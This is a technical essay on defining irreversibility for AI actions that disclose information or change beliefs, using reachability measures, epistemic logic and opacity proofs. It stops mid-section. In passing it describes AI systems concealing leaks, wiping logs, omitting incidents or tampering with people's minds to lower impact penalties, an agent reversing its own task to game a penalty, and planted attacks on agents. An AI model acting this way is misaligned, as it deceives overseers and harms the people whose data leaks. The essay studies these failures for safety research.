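# Specifying irreversibility when an AI system discloses information or changes human beliefs

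## Reversible actions, safety guarantees and effects on what people know

An action is reversible if someone can later undo everything it brought about. Reversibility has become a practical matter in AI safety because AI systems now use tools that change things outside the conversation, such as files, databases, shopping accounts and email. Designers would like a simple rule that lets a system act alone when a mistake is easy to undo and makes it ask a person first when it isn't. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shopping agent that can fill a cart freely but may need approval before it places an order that would be expensive to return.

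The rule is easiest to apply to objects, such as a file that can be restored from a backup or a smashed vase that can't be. It is much less clear how to apply it to a person who has read a secret, learned how to make something dangerous, changed their mind after a persuasive conversation or stopped trusting the system. That person may still be different after every file and object has been restored.

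### The three parts of a safety guarantee

The most ambitious way to use reversibility would be to prove, before a system acts, that its effects will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with this aim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They think testing alone is too weak for high-stakes systems because testers can miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

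Let $S$ be the set of possible world states, $A$ the set of actions the AI system can take, and $O$ the set of observations it can receive.

- A policy $\pi$ takes the system's past observations and actions and returns probabilities for its next action.
- A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right.
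- A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

The guarantee holds relative to the world model $m$, so it is only as reliable as $m$. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and to describe states in enough detail to express it. If a specification requires the system's effects to be reversible, and those effects include changes in what people know, then the states in $S$ have to record what people know. The observations in $O$ don't supply this information, since they are the AI system's observations and not those of the people around it.

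*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but states that they "remain challenging to construct". People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to model a sensor far more rigorously than a social situation. They suggest leaving human behaviour open by having the model specify a set of things each person might do, and having the verifier check the specification against every one of them.

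They also allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If it errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that bound is about 37 percent. The formula requires a bound on the error rate, though. A model that doesn't represent what a reader knows will be wrong about every leak, so a small $\epsilon$ doesn't describe its errors.

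### States, actions and what it takes to undo one

Most work on the side effects of AI systems shares a vocabulary, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out for reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. A *state* describes the environment at one moment, an *action* is something the system can do in a state, a *transition* is the step from one state to the next when the system takes an action, and a *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its actions. In the paper's standard example, a robot has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and there is a vase on the shortest path. Nobody told the robot to avoid the vase, so it walks into the vase and breaks it. This damage is a *side effect* because the task didn't require it, unlike breaking eggs to make an omelette, which is equally irreversible.

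Measuring a side effect requires a *baseline*, a state to compare with the present one. The baseline may be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. *Reachability* is whether, or how easily, the system can get from the present state back to the baseline. Once the vase is broken, no sequence of actions leads back to a baseline in which it is whole.

Research on automated planning defines reversibility similarly. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), which uses the formal planning language STRIPS, calls an action reversible if all its effects can be undone. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish a possible return to the earlier state from a guaranteed one, and assign a cost to each. In their shopping example, every step costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item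 to the cart can always be undone for 1. Undoing a shipped order requires returning the item, searching for it again and trying to add it to the cart, which costs 12 if all goes well. But the item may be gone when the agent tries to add it, and the agent then has to search again, perhaps many times. The agent is certain to get back to the earlier state eventually, assuming that repeated attempts don't fail forever, but the cost has no upper limit.

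Suppose a company's AI assistant has access to email and, while doing another task, sends a customer file to an outsider. The outsider reads the file, and the assistant then deletes the message from every mailbox, including the outsider's. This sequence has four states: before sending, sent but unread, read, and deleted. If a state consists only of the contents of the mailboxes, the state after deletion is the same as the state before sending, and the assistant's action counts as undone.

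Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, would disagree. They grade the tools that AI agents use on a five-level scale, from harmless reading to effects with no dependable recovery, and they set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or system restoring it must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have "seen, received or acted upon the changed state". The emailed file meets the first two requirements but fails the third as soon as the message arrives, even before the outsider opens it. This seems suitably cautious, because the company usually can't tell whether anyone has looked. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe class, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

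Other classifications are more lenient. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification in the same way. This is reasonable if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it doesn't apply to the customer file, which contains nothing to correct. Zhai and colleagues' theory includes an "epistemic state" that they describe as always recoverable, but it covers only the agent's own context and beliefs, not what the recipient has learned.

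Even under the stricter scheme, it is hard to decide who counts as an observer, meaning any person or system that can learn something from what the AI does. If an action changes a record and incidentally sends someone a notification, Waghmare and Sufi grade it by whether the record is recoverable. Sufi's review of a sample of 150 tools put 65 in the most severe class, compared with 34 in the draft registry, partly because of differing assumptions about outside observation. The review is weak evidence about which grades are correct, since Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. It does suggest that whether an action is judged reversible depends a good deal on which observers one counts.

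The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on AI agents with persistent memory offered any rollback mechanism, and some of these mechanisms only reset the agent's own memory.

### Knowledge, belief and epistemic side effects

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, gives a way to describe what the outsider knows, and so what deletion fails to undo. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world the agent considers possible given its information. Suppose the outsider knew that a customer owed the company either nothing, 400 dollars or 900 dollars. The file gives the figure as 900, so after reading it the outsider has one possibility left and knows the debt. Deleting the message removes text from a mailbox, but the other two possibilities would reopen only if the outsider forgot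 the figure.

Communication can change what someone knows without moving any object. The logician Jan van Eijck gives the example of a woman standing outside a room who sees a white object outside with her. Someone tells her that an object inside the room is the same colour, and she concludes that there is a white object in the room. Van Eijck points out that a full account of this has to represent the knowledge or belief of several agents.

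*Belief* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim. It can rise or fall, and the claim may be false. What a person knows has to be true, so they can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly changes your password, you still believe the old one works, but that belief is now false and you no longer know the password.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) brought these notions into the study of side effects. They define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, human or machine. It is an epistemic *side* effect if it was not explicitly part of the actor's objective. They sort such effects into three kinds.

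An AI system can create false beliefs by stating something untrue, doing something that onlookers misread, or changing the world without someone's knowledge. If I eat the cake in the fridge without telling you, you still expect to have it after dinner. An AI system can also cause ignorance, for instance when a robot moves objects to places where their owner won't think to look. And it can create true beliefs that do harm. Klassen and colleagues imagine Bob, who during a pandemic wrongly thinks both that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, and he goes and gets infected. Private information that reaches the wrong person also belongs in this category. In the case of the emailed customer file, the harm comes from the outsider's correct beliefs about the customers.

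The kinds sometimes overlap: changing a password leaves its owner with a false belief about the password and ignorant of the new one. An epistemic side effect need not be bad, and Klassen and colleagues give the example of parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy. They think the bad ones may be more dangerous than broken vases, because beliefs are "largely unobservable". McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, said that people can see physical damage and react to it, but can't inspect what is in somebody's head. The usual reward functions in reinforcement learning don't help, because they depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. Klassen and colleagues got a simulated kitchen robot to avoid some epistemic side effects without explicitly representing the human's beliefs.

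### Four effects and what an undo would have to restore

Before AI researchers studied the harm that true beliefs can do, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An epistemic side effect, by contrast, is a change that has already happened, and it may involve falsehoods as well as truths. Together, the two concepts cover four effects that cannot be physically undone.

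A leaked secret changes what its readers know. In the email example, the readers are one outsider and anyone the outsider tells. The customers, who could be harmed, may never hear of the leak, so their beliefs may not change. Undoing the leak would mean making every reader forget the secret. Deleting the email can make matters worse. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and an outsider who sees a message vanish from the inbox could draw the same conclusion about the file.

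Once hazardous knowledge is published, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, it can reach any number of people, and nobody can list them all. Bostrom distinguishes the hazard of specific data from the hazards of ideas and of attention. A capable developer may need only to hear that something is possible, and drawing attention to facts can raise the risk even if they were already public. Undoing the disclosure would mean reaching all of these people and removing their knowledge of the details, their awareness of the idea and their sense that it is worth pursuing.

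Persuasion changes the listener's beliefs, and the new beliefs may be true or false. Undoing the change would require restoring the listener's earlier degree of confidence. This is at least conceivable, because confidence can rise or fall, and a good counterargument might reverse the change. But the listener would remember both arguments, and may have voted or spent money in the meantime.

Loss of trust changes how people who relied on the AI system, or on the company behind it, expect it to behave. Sometimes it also changes what they expect of each other, which Bostrom's term *norm hazard* covers. Some social norms rest on shared expectations, and information that upsets those expectations can tip a group into a worse pattern, as when people who have been honest with one another come to think that everyone else is cheating. An undo would have to restore all of these expectations together,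 and it is not obvious that it should. A customer who hears about the emailed file and thinks less of the assistant has learned something true, so restoring the old trust would bring back a mistaken belief.

Three possible responses to such an effect are easy to confuse. *Restoration* returns the world to its earlier state, including what others know and believe. *Compensation* makes up for the effect without removing it, for example by paying the customers whose details were leaked. *Revocation* changes the world so that the disclosed information becomes useless, for example by replacing a leaked password.

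Revocation changes what someone knows without changing what they believe, a possibility that Klassen and colleagues identified. The outsider still remembers the old password and may still believe that it opens the account, but the belief is now false. This only helps with facts that somebody can change. The company can replace all the passwords in the customer file by the evening, but it can't change the customers' dates of birth.

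## Why a model of physical states calls a leak reversible

In a model whose states record only the contents of mailboxes, deleting the emailed customer file counts as undoing the leak. The standard measures of irreversibility give the same result when applied to those states, and a formal proof can confirm it. Adding people's memories to the state would fix this, but it would also make almost everything an AI system does in front of people irreversible and give the system a reason to hide what it does.

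### What the measures give for a deleted message

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1 and makes longer routes count for less. With $\gamma_r = 1$, $R(x;y)$ is the highest probability with which any policy ever arrives at $y$. The *unreachability* of a baseline $s'$ from the current state $s$ is

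$$d_{UR}(s;s') = 1 - R(s;s')$$

which is 0 if the system can be certain of getting back and 1 if there is no way back at all.

The email example can be reduced to two states, *message absent* and *message present*. The assistant can send the message, delete it from every mailbox, or wait. The baseline is the starting state, *message absent*. After the assistant sends the message, a single deletion restores the baseline, so the undiscounted unreachability is 0. With a discount of 0.99, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, it is 0.01 because the deletion takes one step. After the deletion, the assistant is in the baseline state, and the measured irreversibility is exactly 0 with or without a discount.

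Krakovna and colleagues prefer a different measure, *relative reachability*, which looks at every state and not only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Relative reachability is the average loss in reachability across all states, compared with the baseline. Each of the two mailbox states is reachable from the other, so the assistant has lost no reachability and the undiscounted score is again 0.

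During training, Krakovna and colleagues subtract this score, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, from the task reward. If a leak scores 0, raising $\beta$ does not increase its penalty. The penalty would then not deter an assistant that could finish sooner by sending the file to a knowledgeable stranger and deleting it afterwards.

Learning the measure from data doesn't help either, as long as the data describe the same two states. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) fit a function that rises over time, on average, as a system acts at random. States that tend to come late, such as those with many broken vases, get high values, and the rise from one state to another measures how irreversible the step is. If a system has two states and steps in either direction are equally likely, the function has the same value in both. A mailbox where random actions send and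 delete equally often is such a system, so the learned measure would also give 0.

### Worlds that the model merges

The arithmetic is correct, but the story contains at least four different worlds and the model has only two states to represent them.

| World | Mailboxes | Outsider | State in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | no file | doesn't know the debts | message absent |
| Sent but unread | file | doesn't know the debts | message present |
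| Read | file | knows the debts | message present |
| Deleted after reading | no file | knows the debts | message absent |

A verifier can validly prove that deletion leads from *message present* to *message absent*. But *message absent* covers two worlds, one in which the outsider knows the secret and one in which the outsider doesn't. The proof guarantees only a return to one of the two, while the company needs to return to the world in which the outsider doesn't know. Deletion does that only if it happens before anyone reads the file.

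This can happen with purely physical states too. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo for a commit in Git, a version-control system, while a merge was still pending. The undo restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but it lost the markers that recorded the pending merge. They caught this because their description of the state included the markers. If they had left the markers out, the undo would have appeared to restore the state fully.

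The merged model also passes a test that one might expect to exclude it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models that are *sound abstractions* of a more detailed reality. Let $f$ be the real dynamics, $a$ the relation that links each real state to its simplified descriptions, and $g$ the dynamics of the simplified model. The abstraction is sound if

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$$

where the composition runs from left to right. Take any real state, let the world move one step and then simplify. The result has to be among those you can get by simplifying first and then letting the model move one step. In other words, the model has to allow for everything that can really happen.

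The two-state mailbox model records only whether the message is absent or present. In both reality and the model, sending the message changes absent to present, reading it leaves it present, and deleting it changes present to absent. If the outsider later sells the customers' details, the mailboxes don't change, and the model represents the sale as a step in which nothing happens. The abstraction is therefore sound, but the leak is still reversible in the model because deletion restores the absent state.

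A sound model includes every real path, so it can show that something never happens. If none of its paths leads to *message present*, no real path puts the file in the outsider's mailbox. Reversibility is a claim that a path back exists, and soundness alone can't establish that, because a sound model may also contain paths that reality lacks. The mailbox model has no such extra paths. It fails because its states leave out the fact needed to express the specification.

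Dalrymple and colleagues separately require a world model to describe states in enough detail to express the specification, which rules this model out. They also note that a more abstract state space may make verification easier and predictions less accurate. This trade-off is dangerous for reversibility because merging states tends to make it easier to prove that a return is possible. In the extreme case, every action is reversible in a model with a single state.

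"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by the safety they would give, and places formally verified, sound abstractions of physical law at level 4. A complete physical model would keep the four worlds apart, because a memory is presumably some physical arrangement in the outsider's brain. But a very coarse model could also meet the level 4 description, and the simplification can remove the distinction.

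The verifier can't cover the outsider just by assuming the worst, using the sets of possible behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for people. The model also needs a state for what the outsider knows, because that determines what the outsider can do. Without that state, if the model allows the outsider to use the customers' details at any time, it allows this in *message absent* even when the assistant never sent anything, so the leak looks no worse than doing nothing. If the model doesn't allow it in *message absent*, it misses the harm after deletion.

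A coarse model can err in either direction. Leaving out the outsider's memory hides a real irreversibility, but leaving out other details can create an apparent one. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a damped pendulum looks irreversible because its usual state space doesn't track the microscopic processes that cause friction.

### The same gap in tools for AI agents

Some current software for AI agents has the same gap, because it classifies actions by their effects on files and databases. Zhai and colleagues class reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page as actions that never need undoing, reasoning that they don't modify the state of the world. But fetching a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can tell the operator a customer's name or account number.

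Waghmare and Sufi used records of 2,158 runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work out which actions different approval rules would have stopped. In 29 of the runs, an attack planted by the benchmark's designers succeeded and Waghmare and Sufi could trace it to a particular action. A rule that requires approval for writes but not reads would have caught 18 of the 29. A rule that also treats web requests as possible disclosures once the agent has read some data would have caught all 29, and would have added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs.

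All 11 extra catches depend on treating a web read as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi reclassified web reads as ordinary reads, the count fell back to 18. The sample is small and selected, and it comes from a model that is now old. They also chose the mappings themselves, and replaying a record can't show what an agent would have done after being stopped. Still, the result is what one would expect from the merged-states argument, because a rule that looks only for changes to stored data misses actions whose only effect is on an observer.

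One can also patch the gap by labelling tools by hand. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. The guard represents the current state as database entries, so the search cannot detect that a recipient has learned something. A disclosure scores 0 only if a human curator has labelled the tool as having an external side effect.

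That is a sensible precaution, but the label applies to the tool and not to the message's contents, so an email confirming a booking would score 0, the same as one containing the customer file. If the curator had entered deletion as the inverse of sending, the search would return an undo path for the leak. Kang and colleagues state that such a path is a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work.

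### Adding memories to the state

If the state leaves out what people know, the natural fix is to add it. Each fact that someone might observe gets a *memory bit*, which is 0 until the person observes the fact and 1 from then on. If we assume *perfect recall*, meaning that observers never forget what they observed, no action turns a bit from 1 back to 0.

The leak now counts as irreversible. Once the outsider has read the file, no sequence of actions leads back to a state in which the outsider's bit is 0, so the unreachability of the starting state is 1. But any act that anyone observes also gets this maximum score, even switching on a lamp if a passer-by notices.

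Krakovna and colleagues had already identified this weakness in the physical case, where breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both score 1. They tested it in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's path to its goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where nobody can recover it, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere harmless. Both pushes make the starting position unreachable, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to prefer the longer route. The agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline they tried.

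The problem is much worse when the state includes memories, because observations are so common. If the starting state is the baseline, the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anyone notices anything, and later disclosures add nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues saw a version of this in another grid world, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it unless the agent takes it off the belt. The starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at 1 and didn't influence the agent's choices. This was harmless there because the agent usually left the sushi alone anyway, but it would be harmful in an assistant with access to customer files.

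Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) reach a similar conclusion in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They consider lowering the weight on an impact penalty until the AI system does something useful, and they worry that no setting may be safe. If people can tell that the system has acted, that fact alone "might get reported, passed on, commented upon", and could affect economic policy or AI development. The system's only options would then be to do nothing or to have a large impact.

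Relative reachability was designed to tell small irreversible changes from large ones, so it might seem to solve the problem. It doesn't, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose there are $k$ memory bits, all 0 in the baseline, and that every physical state remains reachable. There are $2^k$ possible memory states, and from the baseline all of them are reachable. Now one bit becomes 1. The states in which that bit is 0 are gone for good, and these are exactly half of the total:

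$$d_{RR} = \frac{2^{k-1}}{2^k} = 0.5$$

The formula doesn't depend on which bit it is. A leaked password scores 0.5 and a noticed lamp scores 0.5.

The score also depends on the order of events. If $j$ bits are already 1 in the baseline, only $2^{k-j}$ memory states are still reachable, and setting the next bit to 1 removes half of them. The loss is then $2^{-(j+1)}$, which is 0.25 for the second observation and 0.125 for the third. A password leaked after ten trivial observations adds less than 0.0005, whereas a lamp that someone notices first adds 0.5. People also observe things constantly without the AI system's help, so if the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing, $j$ is already large and nearly every leak scores close to 0.

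Recording memories in finer detail doesn't fix this either. If a fact takes up $m$ bits, learning it from a blank start scores $1 - 2^{-m}$. Ten dull one-bit facts score 0.999, while a one-bit secret that could ruin someone still scores 0.5. The measure tracks how much people have learned, which has little to do with how much harm they can do with it.

Krakovna and colleagues mention weighting the states as a possible improvement, since people care much more about being able to reach some than others. This can separate the lamp from the password. If one bit records whether people have noticed the lamp and another whether they know the password, all the weight can go on the state in which they have noticed the lamp but don't know the password. Switching on the lamp in view of others then scores 0, because that state is still reachable, and leaking the password scores 1. But someone has to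 supply the weights, and with $k$ bits there are $2^k$ states to weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, and there are other ways to select which disclosures count.

Another difficulty is that, as Klassen and colleagues observe, relative reachability and similar measures look at how an action affects the agent's *own* future abilities. A leak counts as irreversible in the expanded model only because the assistant can't erase memories. If it could, the state in which the outsider knows nothing would be reachable again, and the leak would count as reversible. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out more generally in *Low-impact agency* that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still keep its options open, so constraints based on reachability limit it less. Such a measure would therefore count fewer disclosures as irreversible as the system gets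 better at tampering with people.

### Why penalising changed beliefs rewards concealment

An AI system that is penalized for every change in what people know can also reduce its penalty by keeping them from finding out. In the expanded model, the leak alone incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the assistant then tells the company what it did, a second memory bit becomes 1 and the total rises to 0.75. The assistant is therefore penalized more for admitting the leak than for keeping quiet, although admitting it would let the company warn its customers and replace their passwords.

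Discussions of low-impact AI have long used the example of a powerful system whose task is to paint every car pink while changing as little else as possible. People seeing that their cars are pink is itself a widespread change, which the system could reduce by obscuring their vision. It could also edit its programmers' brains so that they go on to do whatever they would have done if the system had never acted. Both options follow from the objective as written, though they look absurd. More modest versions, such as wiping a log or leaving an incident out of a report, are well within the abilities of present-day agents.

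One of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions of low impact comes close to requiring concealment. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. They therefore propose to measure an AI system's impact by how hard it is to detect. An ideal reasoner would receive random samples of evidence from the world, perhaps fifty years later, and have to decide whether anyone ever switched the system on. The more evidence the reasoner needs before the odds reach ten to one, the lower the impact.

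This is quite a reasonable test of whether a system has taken over the world, since that would be hard to do without leaving traces. It is a poor test for leaks, because an outsider who uses the customer file discreetly leaves few traces, and even fewer remain if the assistant destroys the evidence.

In experiments, agents have undone the result of their task to lower a penalty of this kind, though only with physical objects. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Their baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, in which case the vase breaks. With discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on. If an agent meant to inform people had the same flaw, it might deliver its message, collect the reward, and then try to make the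 readers disbelieve it.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized once for a change and gains nothing by reversing it later. (Which baseline suits a belief is a separate question.) The agent still has an incentive to keep people from noticing in the first place, because it receives no penalty if nobody notices.

The usual reply is to exempt the intended consequences of the task. We want people to see that their cars are pink, so the system shouldn't be penalized for that. Armstrong and Levinstein work out a version for systems that communicate, in which the penalty covers everything except the content of the system's message. This removes the incentive to hide the message, but they acknowledge that it only confines the risk to the output, "which can still be very dangerous". Confining the risk is real progress if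 the concern is a powerful system that might seize resources, but in disclosure the harm comes from the message itself, which the penalty leaves out.

One could exempt fewer consequences, but then one has to decide which consequences belong to the task. Suppose the system paints the cars with pink nanomachines that keep replicating after the job is done. Their spread follows from completing the task, just as people's surprise does. We would allow the surprise and forbid the replication because we think the first is fine and the second is terrible. But a general impact measure was appealing because designers would not have to write down what is good and bad, and an exemption that relies on this judgement loses much of that advantage. The same problem arises with a customer service assistant. Telling a customer their own balance and telling a stranger the same figure are both consequences of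 answering an email, and only a judgement about who should know the balance distinguishes them.

Naiff and Goel accept that an impact measure depends on what people care about. They note that if impact were measured by displaced mass, a tiny disturbance to the Earth's orbit would eventually count as a bigger impact than killing everyone. But they think judgements of impact are easier to learn than values as a whole, because people who disagree completely about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a big deal. This seems right for the customer file. The outsider may be delighted and the customers furious, but neither would deny that something important had happened.

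I'm less convinced by their suggestion to combine people's judgements by treating an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. Almost any observation matters to somebody. For example, a lamp going on in a house that looks empty matters to a burglar. The rule would bring back the original problem, in which every observed act counts as serious.

Even without these problems, holding beliefs fixed would be the wrong aim. Klassen and colleagues mention earlier work, not intended for safety, that rewards an agent for keeping a human's belief stable, and they note that this may be undesirable if the world is changing. Suppose the customer who owed 900 dollars pays the debt, and the assistant processes the payment without telling the staff. Nobody's memory bit changes, so the penalty for changed beliefs is 0, whereas telling the staff would have incurred a penalty. But the staff now falsely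 believe the customer still owes the money, and may send a collector.

The outsider's case is different because the company does want the outsider to go on not knowing what a customer owes. The company can specify this without scoring everyone's beliefs by using the idea behind opacity, which is to require that nothing the outsider observes ever makes them certain of the amount.

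## Proving that a secret stays secret

Control theorists have defined opacity exactly and can prove it for small systems. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) gives a general definition, in which the observer must never be certain that the system is in a secret state, has been in one or will be in one. The choice of tense matters because a system can hide a fact while it is true and reveal it a moment later, which is just as bad for most secrets.

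### What an observer cannot rule out

Opacity uses epistemic logic's account of knowledge, in which what you know depends on the possibilities your information leaves open. An example in Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* shows how these possibilities change over time. Alice tosses two coins in turn and sees how both land. Bob learns how the first coin landed only after the second toss, and he never learns how the second landed. After the first toss, Bob can't rule out any of the four possible histories (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails). After the second toss he learns, say, that the first coin landed heads, which leaves heads-heads and heads-tails.

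Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, define this in general. A *run* is one complete history of the system. Write $(r,n) \sim_i (r',n')$ if observer $i$ has the same information at moment $n$ of run $r$ as at moment $n'$ of run $r'$, and so can't tell the two apart. Then

$$K_i\varphi \text{ holds at } (r,n) \iff \varphi \text{ holds at every } (r',n') \text{ with } (r,n) \sim_i (r',n')$$

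where $K_i\varphi$ means that observer $i$ knows $\varphi$. At the end of the example, Bob knows that the first coin landed heads, because this is true in both remaining histories. He doesn't know how the second coin landed, because the two histories differ on it.

The set of histories that Bob can't rule out never grows, but the set of situations he might be in *now* can. Before the first coin toss there is one such situation. After it there are two, because Bob doesn't know whether the coin landed heads or tails. He is less sure about the present even though he has forgotten nothing.

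### Secret now and secret then

Yin's definitions apply to a *discrete event system*, a model made up of states and events that move the system from one state to another. The observer knows the model but sees only some of the events, or can't tell certain events apart. From the events they have seen, the observer can work out an *estimate*, the set of states the system may be in now, and a *delayed estimate*, the set of states it may have been in at some earlier moment, given everything they have seen since.

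- *Current-state opacity* holds if no estimate of the present ever lies entirely inside the set of secret states.
- *K-step opacity* holds if, for every moment, the estimate of that moment doesn't fall inside the secret set then or during the next $K$ steps.
- *Infinite-step opacity* holds if it never does, however long the observer watches.

Current-state opacity is the case $K = 0$. A step usually means one observation, though some versions count every event.

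Suppose an outsider can see the emails that a company sends to one customer. The first email, $a$, announces the monthly statement and has the same text for everyone. After this email, the customer is in a secret state $s$ if they owe money and in an ordinary state $u$ if they don't. A customer in $s$ then pays and receives email $b$, which thanks them for clearing their balance. A customer in $u$ receives email $c$, which says that no payment was due.

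| Emails the outsider has seen | Customer's possible states now | Possible states just after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $s$ or $u$ | $s$ or $u$ |
| $a$, then $b$ | debt cleared | $s$ |
| $a$, then $c$ | never owed | $u$ |

The outsider is never certain that the customer currently owes money, because after $a$ they can't tell, and by the time $b$ arrives the customer has paid. The system is therefore current-state opaque. But after $b$ the outsider is certain that the customer owed money when the statement went out, so the system isn't one-step opaque, and therefore isn't infinite-step opaque either.

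This failure is easy to produce. *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which an observer has narrowed the system down to two states and then sees an event possible from only one of them. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) gives a six-state system that hides both its current state and its starting state but isn't infinite-step opaque, because one event can happen only from a secret state.

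K-step opacity suits secrets that soon lose their value. If the company sends every customer a newsletter after the statement, and those in debt have paid by then, the thank-you email comes two observations after the secret moment. The system is then one-step opaque but not two-step opaque. That might be enough for a password that the company is about to replace, but it does little to protect a customer who doesn't want anyone to know about the debt. Steps are also counted in emails, not days, so two emails sent within a minute count as two steps.

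Infinite-step opacity can be checked in finite time if the system is finite. *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) cites a result that puts a limit on how long a verifier has to look ahead. If an observer of an $n$-state system can never uncover a secret moment within the next $2^n - 2$ steps, they can't uncover it later either. The email example has five states, counting the start, so if it is 30-step opaque, its secret stays hidden forever.

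### Why knowledge of the past lasts

The definitions assume perfect recall, which Halpern and colleagues express in terms of runs: an observer who has once ruled out a run never goes back to considering it possible. Let $\hat{q}^{\,k}_j$ be the set of states that the system may have been in at step $k$, given the observations up to step $j$. For every $j \geq k$,

$$\hat{q}^{\,k}_{j+1} \subseteq \hat{q}^{\,k}_j$$

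because any run that fits the first $j+1$ observations also fits the first $j$. Once the outsider's estimate of the statement date has shrunk to $\{s\}$, every later estimate of that date is a subset of $\{s\}$. It can't be empty, since the true run always fits the observations, so it stays $\{s\}$. Nothing that the company sends or deletes afterwards can change it.

The same holds for more than system states. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* calls a claim *stable* if, once true, it stays true for the rest of the run, and *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) includes the result that under perfect recall, knowledge of a stable claim is itself stable. The result follows from an axiom that Halpern and colleagues discuss:

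$$K_i \Box \varphi \Rightarrow \Box K_i \varphi$$

The box means "from now on", so the axiom means that an observer who knows something will always be true will always know it. "The customer owed money on 1 March" is a stable claim, so anyone who knows it also knows it will remain true. By the axiom, they will always know it.

"The customer owes money" isn't stable, so knowledge of it can go stale. The outsider who read the customer file knew that the customer owed 900 dollars that day. If customers can pay without the outsider seeing it, then a week later the outsider can't rule out that the debt is zero. An outsider who overlooks this will go on believing that the customer owes 900 dollars, which may be false. No later event can make it false that the customer once owed 900 dollars. Replacing a leaked password works because it makes the outsider's knowledge of the current password stale.

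In the expanded world model, a memory bit that never returns to 0 is right for a dated fact, such as the debt on 1 March. It is too strict for a fact about the present, because the observer may still remember the observation after they can no longer infer the current state from it.

Perfect recall is a strong assumption. Halpern writes that people and computers have limited resources and forget things, so imperfect recall is the normal case. For proving secrecy, though, the assumption is conservative. An observer who forgets can rule out no more possibilities than one who has seen the same things and remembers them all, so a secret that is safe from the second is also safe from the first. The assumption is less helpful for deciding whether a leak can be undone, because it implies that the observer never forgets what was leaked. That question needs a different model, in which the observer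 may forget.

### Checking every estimate

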